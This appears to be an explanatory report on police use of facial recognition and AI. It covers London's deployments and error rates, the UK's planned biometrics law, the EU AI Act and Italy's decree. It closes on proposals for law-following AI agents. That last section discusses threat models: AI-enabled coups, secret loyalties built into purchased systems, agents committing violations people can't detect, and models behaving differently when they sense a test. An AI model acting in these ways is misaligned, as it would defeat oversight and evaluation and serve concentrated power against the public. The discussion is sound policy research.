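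The true share of alerts that were wrong could be somewhat higher. The 2026 list includes about 50 alerts that the Met counted as correct but did not confirm. If all 50 or so were wrong, the share would be about 2.3%.

Average rates are also a poor measure of Thompson's own risk. Someone who resembles a person on the watchlist is much more likely than others to be flagged, and may be flagged again every time he passes a camera. Thompson told the court that he feared this would happen to him.

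Now that few alerts are false, Big Brother Watch (2025) emphasises instead that most of the people flagged were not wanted for arrest. Arrests equalled 46% of alerts in the year to September 2025 and 52% in 2026. But an alert can be correct without leading to an arrest, because police also look for people under court orders. The Home Office says police used the technology to stop 86 registered sex offenders at the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival and arrested seven of them for breaking their conditions. Whether such checks justify scanning everyone else depends on proportionality, which the High Court did not consider.

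### How many offenders the cameras catch

The technology was most productive at the carnival, where eight deployments over two days in August 2026 produced 221 alerts, one of them false, and 129 arrests. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports that more than a quarter of the force's live facial recognition arrests in the year to September 2025 involved violence against women and girls, including rape and strangulation.

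Other deployments have achieved much less. British Transport Police spent £320,000 on a trial at London railway stations that scanned more than 500,000 faces. It produced one false match and no arrests directly from facial recognition, as Liang (2026) reports in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*. At the Met's 2026 rate of about one arrest for every 3,100 faces, the trial would have led to about 160 arrests. The watchlist or the choice of stations may explain the difference, but good results in one place don't guarantee them in another.

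The fixed cameras in Croydon led to 173 arrests. The Home Office says crime in the area fell by 10.5% compared with the previous year. Without figures for similar areas that had no cameras, it is impossible to tell how much of this fall the cameras caused.

### Differences by race

Eight of the ten people falsely flagged in the year to September 2025 were Black. The sample was small, as the Met said, but chance alone does not explain this very well. Suppose 40% of the people who passed the cameras were Black, about three times their share of London's population. If the system were equally likely to flag anyone wrongly, the chance of eight or more of the ten being Black would be about 1%.

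The software might be worse at distinguishing Black faces, but the watchlist could also cause the difference. If it contains a disproportionate number of Black people, a Black passer-by is compared with more faces that resemble his own, so the software has more chances to misidentify him even if it is equally accurate for everyone.

The Met relies on tests by the National Physical Laboratory, which found no statistically significant difference between ethnic groups at the thresholds police normally use. However, errors at those thresholds are so rare that a test may not reveal a real difference. The laboratory did find more false matches for Black people at lower thresholds.

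In its annual report, the Met says its alerts are racially imbalanced because it sends cameras to crime hotspots, which often overlap with poorer communities. SW Londoner counters that arrests from live facial recognition don't follow the distribution of offences across London. Published records can't settle this for 2026 because the Met's list of deployments doesn't give anyone's race.

### The planned statute

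The government consulted on a new law from 4 December 2025 to 12 February 2026 and received 1,261 completed online submissions and 588 emails. The Home Office planned to respond within 12 weeks, according to its *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025), but published its response on 4 November 2026, almost nine months after the consultation closed.

The new rules would be part of a Police Reform Bill covering England and Wales. They would apply to police and to other public bodies that use biometric systems for law enforcement or certain kinds of safeguarding, according to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026). The law would also cover technologies similar to facial recognition, and Parliament could add others later.

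The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) says the law will give authorised bodies specific powers and obligations. Systems would have to pass independent tests for bias by age, gender and race. A legally binding code of practice would set detailed standards for police. Shops and other businesses that use facial recognition against crime would have a separate code.

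A new watchdog would take over and expand the work of existing oversight bodies. It would check whether police followed the rules, advise ministers on new technologies and, in extreme cases, seek injunctions against forces. Unlike Thompson and Carlo, it would have public money and official powers.

The law would also require police use of facial recognition to be proportionate and "intelligence led". The Home Office says this means police would use it only when officers believe wanted people could be present in an area. With watchlists as long as the Met's, this requirement may exclude very little, because an officer could believe that wanted people might be present on almost any busy street. In 2026 the cameras produced about one alert for every 1,600 faces. At that rate, police could expect about six alerts if 10,000 people walked past.

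Shorter watchlists would make the test more meaningful. Sarah Jones, the policing minister, has said she would not expect police to use the technology to find her over an unpaid parking fine, according to TechRadar's *UK policing minister promises new facial recognition camera laws after criticism*. Few people would disagree, but Parliament will have to decide harder cases, such as whether police may use it to find someone wanted for shoplifting or for missing a court date.

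### Reservations and objections

As Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, William Webster oversees how police use these technologies. He supports the plan but says it lacks detail. In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he asks how the law will define necessity and proportionality, who will decide whether a technology works and is acceptable, and whether the new watchdog will have enough money. He also asks which safeguards will be in the act and which in the code.

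That last question matters because governments can usually change a code more easily than an act. Asress Gikay, a law lecturer at Brunel University, proposes in his *Response to the UK Government's Consultation on New Legal Framework* (Gikay, 2026) that an act set the general rules, oversight and key safeguards, and that secondary legislation deal with specific technologies, so that the law can adapt. Secondary legislation suits technical standards such as accuracy, but rules on who can be on a watchlist, and for which offences, belong in the act because they affect people's rights more directly.

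Campaigners have mixed views on a new law. Big Brother Watch's *BBW Response to Home Office Consultation on Police Use of FRT* (2026) welcomed the consultation but complained that facial recognition had spread through police forces and businesses without specific legislation. In June 2026 digital rights groups sent the Home Office a joint letter listing what they saw as the "minimum, necessary" protections, according to Computer Weekly's *Civil society* (2026). But after the November announcement, privacy groups called the cameras "an indiscriminate tool". Better watchlist rules would not answer this objection, because the cameras would still have to scan everyone who passed.

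They also object that police are expanding their use of the technology before the law is in place. In June the Met announced plans to use it in the West End and Soho, and critics accused police of "rushing ahead", as Computer Weekly reported in *Met pushes ahead with major facial-recognition expansion* (2026). The government has also spent £11 million to triple the number of camera vans available to forces in England and Wales. Once police have bought the equipment and come to rely on it, Parliament may find it harder to impose strict limits. The bill had still not reached Parliament when Webster made his statement on 17 November.

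### Whether police policy was an adequate substitute

Police can reasonably argue that they managed well enough without a statute. The Bridges ruling exposed serious gaps in the rules, and the Met's later policy filled the two that mattered most in that case. The force publishes the result of every deployment, and its false alert rate has fallen sharply. Lindsey Chiswick, who leads its work on the technology, says no false alert has led to an arrest, according to The Star's *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (2026).

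A policy is also quicker to change than a statute. Sir Mark Rowley, the Met's commissioner, argues that policing "will fail if it is not allowed to keep pace with criminals" (quoted in *London police to extend use of live facial recognition, drones*, Digital Journal, 2026). If Parliament had legislated in 2016, it might have banned a technology that later became much more accurate, or set standards that were soon too low.

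But the Met can also loosen its policy. It reviews its documents every year, and the High Court's approval applies only to the September 2024 version. The Met says it has written a separate policy for a six-month trial in which a small number of officers start a face search themselves to identify someone. The judges did not examine that policy.

Relying on the courts has other weaknesses. Somebody has to bring a case, usually after police have been using the technology for years, and judges answer only the questions the claimants raise. A ruling on one force's policy doesn't make the others follow the same rules. The College of Policing's *Live facial recognition* gives forces common guidance, but Webster still noticed differences between forces when he observed deployments in 2026.

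Police policy and the courts have therefore been a fairly good way to stop individual officers from using the cameras arbitrarily, but a poor way to decide whether police should scan millions of people to make about 1,500 arrests. There are good arguments on both sides, but the Met should not have been the one to decide, because it wanted to use the technology.

A statute might not have spared Thompson. His brother was suspected of a serious violent offence, so even a strict law would probably have allowed police to put the brother on a watchlist, and the two men would still have looked alike. A rule on what officers must do when someone disputes a match would have helped Thompson more. It could specify what proof of identity they must accept and how long they may keep the person waiting. The Home Office's November announcement does not mention such a rule, but the promised code of practice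 could include one.

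## The European Union's rules for police use of AI

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans some police uses of AI and sets conditions for others. Its bans on certain kinds of crime prediction and live facial recognition took effect in February 2025, before live recognition had become routine in most member states. Britain's Home Office announced its planned statute ten years after London's first trial of the technology. But the EU has postponed most of the Act's duties to test, log and supervise police systems until December 2027.

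The Act binds the companies that supply AI systems and the organisations that use them, including police forces. It does not cover systems that states use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The bans on police uses rest on the EU's powers over data protection, according to *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. As a result, the bans largely do not bind police forces in Denmark and Ireland, which have opt-outs from EU rules on policing.

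### Predicting who will commit a crime

Article 5 of the Act forbids using AI to predict whether someone will commit an offence "based solely on" profiling or an assessment of personality. Profiling means automatically evaluating a person from data about them. Examples in the Act's preamble include nationality, place of birth, number of children, debts and type of car.

Suppose a man called Weber is 19, owes money and lives in a poor district. EU rules prohibit police from using AI to predict from these facts alone that he is likely to commit a burglary. If police find his fingerprint on a broken window, they may use AI to help assess whether he took part in a break-in, because their suspicion already rests on a verifiable fact linked to a crime.

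The law is less clear if the software adds Weber's two old convictions to his age, debts and address. Its prediction may then not rest "solely" on profiling. Another part of the Act treats systems that assess past criminal behaviour as high-risk, which means police can use them under certain conditions. A supplier might escape the ban just by adding criminal records. Ben Green found a similar weakness in bans on "solely" automated decisions.

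The ban also does not cover most predictions about places. A map like the Met's, which scores small areas on their crime records, would generally be lawful, although residents of high-scoring areas may meet more police as a result.

National constitutions can set stricter limits. In February 2023 Germany's Constitutional Court ruled that laws in Hesse and Hamburg gave police too much freedom to analyse combined databases with software. The court allowed such analysis but required legislators to specify how serious a threat must be before police can use the more intrusive kinds.

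### Live identification in public places

The Act calls live facial recognition "real-time remote biometric identification", a term that also covers recognising people by their voice or walk. Police may not use it in publicly accessible places, apart from the three exceptions described in Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*:

- finding missing people, or particular victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation
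- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life, or a foreseeable terrorist attack
- finding a suspect in one of 16 listed kinds of serious crime, if the offence carries a maximum sentence of at least four years

The list includes murder, rape, drug trafficking and armed robbery, but not burglary or ordinary theft.

Police can't rely on these exceptions until their own country passes a law that allows it. Even then, a judge or an independent authority must approve each use in advance. In an emergency, police can start before getting approval, as the European Commission's *Recital 35* explains, but they must request it within 24 hours. If the request is refused, they must stop and delete the results. They may never make a decision that harms someone's legal position on the basis of a match alone.

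The EU's rules would stop most of what London's Metropolitan Police does with live facial recognition. The force looks for thousands of people at once, including some who are under court orders. In the EU, a judge would have to approve a search for specified people, at a particular time and place, for one of the permitted purposes.

Article 5 also bans AI systems that build face databases by indiscriminately copying pictures from the internet or security camera footage. This seems to describe Clearview, the service that returned Angela Lipps's name. It is less clear whether police break the ban by searching a database that a company has already built. Older data protection law can sometimes cover such searches, and Sweden's regulator used it in 2021 to fine the country's police 2.5 million kronor for using Clearview.

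### Testing, supervision and the two-person check

The Act classes many other police tools as high-risk, including face searches on recorded images, lie detectors, software that judges the reliability of evidence, and many systems that profile suspects. Suppliers must test these systems for accuracy and make them log their own operation. Police must keep the logs for at least six months, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*, and put trained people with the authority to overrule the system in charge of it. Under the Act, these supervisors should be able to understand a system's limits, stop it, and remain aware of automation bias.

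These duties mostly do not apply to two products from earlier sections. The high-risk list does not mention software that drafts police reports, so a European force could probably use something like Draft One without meeting the duties, although an invented confession can do as much harm as a false face match. AI personas have a separate exemption. People must normally be told when they are talking to a machine, but this rule does not apply to systems that the law authorises for detecting or investigating crime, unless the public uses them to report offences.

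Under the Act's stricter rule for facial recognition, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. But EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration and border control if legislators consider it disproportionate. Police are among the main users of facial recognition, so the exemption could remove much of the rule's value.

The experiments on human review suggest that a second person comparing the same two faces may add little. The Act does not require either reviewer to find out where the suspect was at the time of the crime.

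Suppliers and public bodies must register high-risk systems in an EU database. Entries for policing go into a secure section that only the European Commission and certain national authorities can read. Some secrecy is reasonable, since technical details might help criminals avoid detection. But defence lawyers and journalists will not be able to look up which face search system a police force uses or check whether the force registered it. The Dutch police chatbot's public entry shows that a government can choose to publish more.

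### Searches of recorded footage

The Act is much more permissive about recordings. Verfassungsblog's *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (2024) explains that a live system captures, compares and identifies faces immediately, while a "post" system works later from stored images. Police who use a post system to look for a known suspect need approval from a judge or an administrative authority, in advance or within 48 hours.

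Police don't need approval for the "initial identification" of a possible suspect based on verifiable facts linked to the offence, according to the text in myctrl.tools' *Article 26.10*. This exception covers one of the most common kinds of face search, in which police have a picture and want a name. The South Wales search that led police to a violent attacker and the search that led them to Lipps would both have qualified. In both cases, police would still have needed more than the match to make an arrest.

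### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU technology law. Legislators separated out the AI changes so they could pass them before the August deadline, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The new regulation appeared in the EU's official journal on 24 July, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), and took effect three days later.

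The delay lasts 16 months for most police systems. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) confirms that the delay covers law enforcement, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* gives 2 December 2027 as the date when users' duties begin. Those duties include keeping logs and getting approval for searches of recordings. The two-person check is also delayed. The Act gives public authorities until August 2030 for systems they already use.

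The Omnibus left the bans on crime prediction and live identification in place. Applying the bans first is sensible in one respect, because a ban needs less preparation than a testing regime. But most European police facial recognition uses recordings, which fall under the postponed rules.

### An example: finding a suspect in a crowd

Suppose police in a member state are looking for Marek, a murder suspect who has a ticket for an open-air concert on Saturday. They want to scan everyone at the gates. The table shows what the Act requires of them.

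| Requirement | Exception | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| A national law that allows live searches for murder suspects | None | Yes |
| An assessment of the effect on fundamental rights | None | Yes, but the article with the details is postponed |
| Registration in the closed part of the EU database | In an emergency, police can register afterwards | Yes, as a condition of live use |
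| Approval for a limited time, place and set of people | In an emergency, police can ask within 24 hours | Yes |
| Two people separately confirm a match | EU or national law can remove this | No |
| Evidence besides the match before any decision that harms someone legally | None | Yes |
| Notice to the national data protection and market surveillance authorities | Police leave out sensitive operational details | Yes |
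| Logs kept for at least six months | EU or national law can set another period | No |

On Saturday the system flags a man at the gate. One officer compares the two pictures, thinks they show the same person and sends colleagues to stop him. In December 2026 the Act does not require a second person to check the match. It is unclear whether a short stop counts as a decision that harms him legally, although an arrest certainly would. If the man only looks like Marek, his experience could be much like Shaun Thompson's near London Bridge. The Act does not say how officers should treat someone who disputes a match.

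If the system finds nobody, police could search the concert's recordings on Monday. From December 2027, they would need approval for this search because Marek is already a known suspect. Until then, waiting would let them search without a judge's approval. The ban on live identification also covers "limited short delays", which should prevent police from avoiding it by waiting ten minutes. It doesn't specify a number of minutes or hours, but waiting until Monday would almost certainly be long enough. A 2016 EU directive on police data would still require the search to be strictly necessary.

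### Italy's decree

Some governments have begun to use the exceptions. In Germany, police in Frankfurt have used live facial recognition near the main railway station since July 2025 under a Hesse state law. Italy's government approved a national decree on 4 August 2026, and on 1 October *Italy switches on real-time facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026) reported that the country was deploying the technology.

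Il Sole 24 Ore's *Facial recognition* reports that Article 8 of the decree lets police use live identification to prevent specific threats and to look for missing people and certain victims. Senior commanders make the request, and a public prosecutor decides. Permission lasts up to 15 days, can be extended once for the same length, and must name the area and the people police are looking for. On this description, Italian police could not use Article 8 to look for Marek unless they thought he was about to hurt someone else.

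Letting a prosecutor decide is legally risky because the EU's Court of Justice held in 2021, in an Estonian case, that a prosecutor who directs an investigation is not independent enough to approve access to phone records. Italy could answer that a search for a missing child is not a prosecution, so the prosecutor can be neutral. *Riconoscimento facciale e intelligenza artificiale, più garanzie. Tutto il decreto* (Vinciguerra, 2026) instead describes checks by both a prosecutor and a judge, which would largely meet the court's objection. The two accounts may concern different parts of the decree.

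Article 10 of the draft caused more trouble. It let police collect the biometric data of everyone passing through sensitive places, such as squares and stadiums, and keep it for seven days in case somebody committed a crime. *EU warns Italy over facial recognition* (Magenta, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying that the EU does not want AI used "to monitor people's daily movements". The government replied that collecting the data and identifying people were separate stages, and that identification would happen only after an offence.

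That reply is fairly strong on the ban on live identification, since a comparison made days later is not live. It is weaker on the ban on indiscriminately building face databases from camera footage. If software turns every face in a stadium into searchable data before any crime has happened, the result looks a lot like such a database, even if police delete it after a week. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, said the plan went against "the spirit of European legislation".

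The government changed the decree's provisions on collecting biometric data before approving it, according to Il Post's *È stato approvato il decreto sul riconoscimento facciale, con qualche modifica* (2026). Vinciguerra reports that the final version rules out a permanent biometric archive but otherwise keeps the same structure.

Another dispute concerns data from searches that police carry out without permission. Police must delete it, unless it was "lawfully obtained on another legal basis". Italy's data protection authority warned that this phrase was too vague, and Il Sole 24 Ore reports that the government left it undefined. The idea comes from the AI Act's preamble, which lets police keep *input* that they acquired legally under another law, such as ordinary security footage. The Italian wording refers to data in general, so police might try to keep the matches as well.

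In other respects the decree is stricter than the Act. Before automated results affect anyone's rights, a qualified person must review them and record the review, according to Il Sole 24 Ore. Pace (2026) reported in *Riconoscimento facciale, la commissione Affari europei della Camera ha rinviato il voto* that the draft required tamper-proof logs to be kept for five years, ten times the Act's minimum.

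### Hungary and the banned Pride march

In March 2025 Hungary's parliament passed a law that allowed police to ban Pride marches in the name of child protection. The law made attending a banned march a minor offence, with a maximum fine of 200,000 forints (about €500), and let police use facial recognition to identify people suspected of any minor offence. Huge crowds still marched through Budapest that June, and police later said they would not take action against the participants.

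Identifying the marchers live would clearly have broken the AI Act, because attending a march is not on its list of serious crimes. But Hungarian police normally send a picture to a state forensic institute, which runs the search, so the government could call this a search of recordings. Digital rights groups argued that a system able to identify people while the march was still going on should count as live. The Act does not define "short delays", so it allows both readings.

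If the searches did count as recorded, the Act would give marchers little protection until December 2027, when it will forbid untargeted searches that have no link to a crime. Human rights law already offers more protection. In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), police had used facial recognition to identify a man who demonstrated alone and peacefully on the Moscow metro, and a Moscow court had fined him for a minor offence. The European Court of Human Rights found that Russia had violated his rights to privacy and free expression under the European Convention on Human Rights, which also binds Hungary.

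A person who stayed at home for fear of the cameras would have had difficulty using either law, because they would have had no match to challenge and no fine to appeal.

### Complaints against police

The clearest success for the Act's bans so far is at Prague's airport, where Czech police switched off live facial recognition in August 2025 after using it since 2018. Iuridicum Remedium, a Czech digital rights group, had long argued that the system was illegal, and campaigners credited the Act with ending it.

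Most other cases have relied on older law. In Austria, police compared a photograph from a protest with more than 600,000 stored faces and opened a criminal investigation into an innocent person. The digital rights group epicenter.works complained, and the data protection authority ruled that the police had acted unlawfully (the group's account is *Austrian Data Protection Authority finds police's use of ex post facial recognition*). For now, the AI Act places few limits on searches like this.

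Software at Rome's Olimpico stadium could compare a suspect's face with those of all the spectators after a crime. IrpiMedia, an Italian investigative outlet, reports that a company tested such technology there in 2014, scanning 22,000 fans to find five people. In March 2025, the interior minister assured senators that the stadium's system complied with privacy rules. Just over two months later, the data protection authority objected and the ministry suspended the system. The August 2026 decree could now provide the missing legal basis, so the authority's intervention may only have delayed the system.

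These regulators can stop an unlawful practice. The AI Act also lets people complain to a regulator, but it doesn't give those harmed a new right to compensation. The Commission proposed a separate law that would have made it easier to sue over harm caused by AI, then announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. Someone in Lipps's position would have to rely on data protection law and national rules on wrongful arrest. The Act allows fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's turnover for banned practices, but each country decides how far fines apply to its public authorities, so a supplier could be fined even if the police force that used its product is not.

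### Whether the exceptions hollow out the bans

Critics say the Act promises more than it delivers. Antigone, an Italian group that campaigns on prisons and criminal justice, is only partly right to object that police can use high-risk systems without the formal safety assessments that other sectors need. In an emergency, police may start using a system that has not passed an assessment, but they must then ask a regulator for permission and discard the results if it refuses. Antigone argues more convincingly that the postponement makes it more important for national law not to loosen the rules further.

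The national security exclusion may be more serious, because governments have some freedom to decide what counts as national security. It applies only to systems that states use exclusively for that purpose, so a police force can't avoid the Act by occasionally lending its cameras to an intelligence service. But an intelligence service with its own system could scan the crowd at Marek's concert without following any of the steps in the table.

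The criticism is weakest on live recognition by police. A force needs a national law and a judge's approval, and it may use live recognition only for a short list of purposes and to look for specified people. Prague shows that failing to meet one of these conditions can end a programme. The criticism is much stronger on searches of recorded footage and crime prediction, where a supplier or police force can often stay within the rules by changing the data slightly or waiting a day.

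### What police lose

Supporters of police facial recognition complain that the rules restrict police too much. During negotiations over the Act, several governments wanted more freedom for their police, while the European Parliament wanted a complete ban on biometric identification in public spaces. Pace reported that Giulio Terzi di Sant'Agata, who chairs the Italian Senate's EU policy committee, defended the decree by saying that police need adequate tools for new security challenges.

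The Act does make it harder for police to find some suspects. An EU force could not have run the Met's most productive deployments of the year, at the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, in the same way. Some of the people arrested may have been wanted for rape or serious violence, which are on the Act's list of crimes, but a judge would have needed to approve a search for each of them. Police could not have used the cameras to search for a burglar, even one with 20 victims, because burglary is not on the list.

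The Act's supporters can answer that police keep the tools with the best record of solving serious crimes. Police may still run a picture of an unknown attacker through a face search, and they can look for a kidnapped child or a terrorist in real time. The EU has mostly given up routinely scanning crowds for large numbers of wanted people. Pasquale Stanzione, who chairs Italy's data protection authority, takes a similar middle position. He says facial recognition has significant investigative value when police use it in a limited way with safeguards, but he opposes using it for mass surveillance.

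Whether the rules are worth the lost arrests is a political judgement, and the EU at least made it through elected institutions. Better evidence may follow, because national authorities must report each year on live identification and the Commission must publish combined figures. The figures will show how often police use the exceptions, but the offenders missed because of the rules will be harder to count.

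## Proposals for AI police that obey the law and can be audited

The EU's rules and Britain's planned statute mostly assume that a human officer will act on what a machine reports. Some legal scholars are considering future AI agents that enforce the law themselves with little human involvement. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) describes how agents could watch security cameras for traffic offences and issue fines, and how they might in time decide which laws to enforce, how, and against whom.

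Such AI agents would not need robot bodies. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) expect that government AI agents could start legal proceedings, search tax records, operate drones and even give orders to human officers.

### The case for machine officers

Supporters of automation start from the failings of human police, who get tired, panic and cover for one another. In a study published in 2000, David Weisburd and colleagues surveyed more than 900 American officers, and 61% said that police don't always report even serious crimes by colleagues who abuse their authority. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has long made a similar case about soldiers. He argues that a robot with no need to protect itself could hold its fire for longer and could report crimes that a soldier's comrades would hide.

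A police force could also test a machine in ways it can't test a recruit. It could run an AI agent through 10,000 simulated traffic stops, repeat them with only the driver's race changed, and count how often the outcome differed. Once the agent was in use, the force could log every step it took. If the logs revealed a fault, the developer could correct every copy overnight, whereas retraining 1,000 constables takes months and some of them will ignore the training. O'Keefe and colleagues add that some people will always break the law, but nobody has to build or deploy an AI agent that does.

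These advantages matter only if police use them. Axon could have kept Draft One's drafts from the start but chose not to. A shared model also spreads mistakes as quickly as corrections. Kolt points out that a handful of companies' models will probably underlie most agents, so agents that look separate may all make the same error. If a model misunderstood the law on searches, it would affect everyone the police search until somebody noticed, rather than just the people on one constable's beat.

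### Why it matters that officers can refuse

Leaders who want to use the police or army for repression need many people to cooperate. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners detained President Mikhail Gorbachev and planned to storm the Russian parliament building. Members of the KGB's elite Alpha unit refused to take part, and the coup collapsed within days.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that if AI systems could do the jobs of soldiers, police and officials, a small group or even one person could seize power without them. People who seized power in the past needed their help, and any of them could refuse, leak the plan or work slowly.

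The three authors describe several ways this could happen. A head of government could replace officers with systems designed to obey him personally. Someone at an AI company could build a secret loyalty into a system that the government then buys without knowing about it. A few people could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to plan a takeover or attack computer networks. The first is the most direct danger in policing, because a leader could present it as ordinary modernisation.

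Suppose a president orders the unlawful arrest of an opposition politician. The operation needs 20 officers, and each has a 90% chance of obeying. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 obey is:

0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12, or 12%

Twenty copies of one AI model would probably all respond the same way to the same order. If the model has a 90% chance of obeying the president, there is about a 90% chance that all 20 copies will obey.

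Real officers don't decide independently, and they often obey terrible orders. The historian Christopher Browning describes how, in July 1942, the commander of a German police battalion in occupied Poland offered to excuse men who did not feel able to shoot the Jews of Józefów. Only about a dozen of nearly 500 stepped forward at first, and the battalion killed about 1,500 people that day. So officers' refusal is an unreliable safeguard, but a force of obedient machines would not have that safeguard.

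The loss would also matter in everyday abuses of power. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a prison warden who wants to punish an inmate for insulting a guard. The warden forges a doctor's note, so the pharmacist stops the inmate's medicine, which permanently damages the inmate's eyesight. The inmate could sue a human warden under a federal civil rights statute, and the state would probably pay the damages.

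If an AI agent ran the prison and did the same thing, the inmate could not sue the agent, because the statute applies only to a "person". The pharmacist was deceived and did not knowingly break the law, and the state may be immune. A court might still hold an official liable for putting a dangerous system in charge, but the inmate would have to prove much more than that the note was forged. Someone arrested on the orders of an AI agent could face the same difficulty.

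### Agents designed to refuse illegal orders

O'Keefe and colleagues propose that the law require AI agents in sensitive government jobs to refuse illegal orders. An "AI henchman" is loyal to the person it works for and obeys the law only when breaking it might get that person into trouble. A law-following agent is also loyal, but it won't break the law for anyone, including its boss.

The plan begins by giving AI agents legal duties without legal rights, an arrangement that has partial precedents. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, compares such agents with Spanish entities that have no legal personality. Under Spanish law, for example, an inheritance can be a taxpayer before anyone has accepted it, although it isn't a person or a company.

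Developers would then train agents to follow the law in general. Earlier scholars mostly imagined programmers translating a few statutes into fixed rules. O'Keefe and colleagues think this translation is no longer necessary, because language models can read statutes and court rulings, look up changes and ask a lawyer about hard cases.

A government would have to show that an agent reached a minimum score on a test of lawful behaviour before deploying it. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) stresses that the test must cover cases in which somebody tells the agent to break the law. The longer article compares this requirement with existing rules that keep convicted felons out of the FBI. It recommends tests over lawsuits after the event because AI violations may be hard to detect and governments and officials often have immunity from damages.

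Other measures would make a lawless agent harder to deploy. Courts could cancel its orders, other government agents could refuse to deal with it, and chip makers could design hardware that runs only certified agents. Such hardware would give the certifiers a great deal of power.

Suppose a police chief orders an AI agent to put the organisers of a lawful protest on a facial recognition watchlist. The agent checks the rules, finds no ground for listing them, refuses and records the order. The chief then makes up a claim that one organiser is suspected of assault. That would be a lawful reason to list the organiser if it were true, and the agent may have no way to know that it isn't.

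This is a serious gap in the proposal. The pharmacist in the prison example did not knowingly break the law, and a law-following agent in his place could have been deceived by the same forged note. The agent would need to demand evidence, such as a crime report with a named complainant, and send doubtful cases to somebody outside the chief's control. Even so, the chief would have had to invent an accusation and leave a record of it, which he might not risk.

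### Who would settle what the law means

To refuse illegal orders, an agent needs some way to decide what is illegal. If it relied entirely on its own reading of the law, it might act across the whole country on conclusions that no judge would accept. O'Keefe and colleagues find it more appealing to have the agent predict how a court would rule. American federal judges already do something similar when they apply state law to a question that the state's courts have not settled.

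The prediction would have to be about the law alone. An agent should not conclude that an arrest is legal just because a judge might take a bribe, evidence could disappear or the president might pardon everyone involved. Also, many rules that bind the government never reach a court, so the agent would have no ruling to predict.

The law on policing changes often and varies by place, as with the court orders on immigration stops around Los Angeles. Software could apply each ruling in the right counties on the day it took effect, probably more reliably than thousands of officers who learn of it in a briefing.

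That speed would also make each judge more powerful. One mistaken ruling could change the behaviour of every agent at once, so O'Keefe and colleagues suggest panels of randomly chosen judges hear these disputes first.

The president presents a harder problem because he can issue interpretations of the law that bind the executive branch, usually through the Justice Department. O'Keefe and colleagues ask, without answering, whether Congress could require the executive branch to use AI agents that sometimes refuse to follow those interpretations. If it couldn't, the safeguard could be weakest against the person with the most power to misuse the agents, since a president might only have to declare his orders lawful first.

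### Unjust laws and hidden violations

A law-following agent would enforce bad laws as faithfully as good ones. After the banned Pride march in Budapest, police took no action against the participants, but an agent designed to obey Hungarian law might have identified and fined thousands of them. An agent that also gave weight to European human rights law might have refused, but someone would have had to decide in advance which law took precedence.

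O'Keefe and colleagues reply that the alternative is to let AI companies choose the values their systems follow. They argue that laws in a democracy have more legitimacy than the opinions of a company's staff, and that there are established ways to settle disputes about them. They also leave room for AI agents to use moral reasoning. Their reply works well in a country where elections and courts function, but a leader who controls parliament can change the law to make an order legal before he gives it.

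It is also unclear whether anyone can reliably build such an agent. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that current training methods often fail and an agent may break the law even when its owner wants it to comply. Kolt warns that very capable agents might avoid obvious violations but commit ones that people can't easily detect. Models can often tell when they are being tested and may behave differently, so a good score in 10,000 simulated traffic stops might not predict how an agent behaves in real ones.

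Strict testing could also cause the government to fall behind in adopting AI. O'Keefe and colleagues call this perhaps the most significant objection, because public services would improve more slowly and rival countries might not wait. They are confident that careful rules could avoid the problem but have not written them. They also don't yet say which laws agents should have to follow, beyond giving priority to the core of constitutional, criminal and injury law.

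Work on these questions is at an early stage. More than 40 scholars, mainly from law and computer science, discussed them at a workshop in August 2025. The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) summarises their ideas without presenting them as a consensus.

### Fifty-two versions of a speed limit

Speed limits look like the easiest laws to automate because the limit and the car's speed are both numbers. Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog and colleagues tested this in *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*, which two of them presented at a Stanford conference in April 2013, according to Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013).

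According to a blog post from the Oxford Uehiro Centre, a group of ethicists, the team fitted a car with a sensor that recorded its speed during an hour-long commute. They gave the data to 52 programmers, who each worked alone to write a program to count speeding violations and issue mock tickets.

All 52 programs assessed the same drive, but they issued anywhere from no tickets to one for every sensor reading above the limit. For example, if the sensor took a reading every second and the driver was over the limit for a total of ten minutes, the strictest program would have issued 600 tickets.

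The programmers disagreed because the law left some choices to them. Slashdot, a technology news site, quotes the researchers asking whether each reading is a separate offence or a continuous stretch of speeding counts as one, and whether a longer stretch should be a more serious offence. A programmer also has to decide how far over the limit a car must be to count as speeding, and whether a driver who slows down for three seconds and speeds up again has offended twice.

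Traffic officers rarely have to answer these questions. An officer who sees a speeding car pulls it over, which ends the offence, and writes one ticket or lets the driver off with a warning. Legislators could leave the details vague because nobody was able to measure every second of every journey.

Automation moves this discretion from the officer to the programmer, who may have no legal training and never sees the driver. One group in the experiment received a specification that lawyers had reviewed, and their results still varied, though less.

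The experiment predates modern language models, and its programmers wrote fixed rules. An AI agent could look up how courts have treated continuous speeding, and it might notice that 600 tickets for one commute is absurd. But if the courts haven't decided a question, the agent has to choose an answer, as the programmers did.

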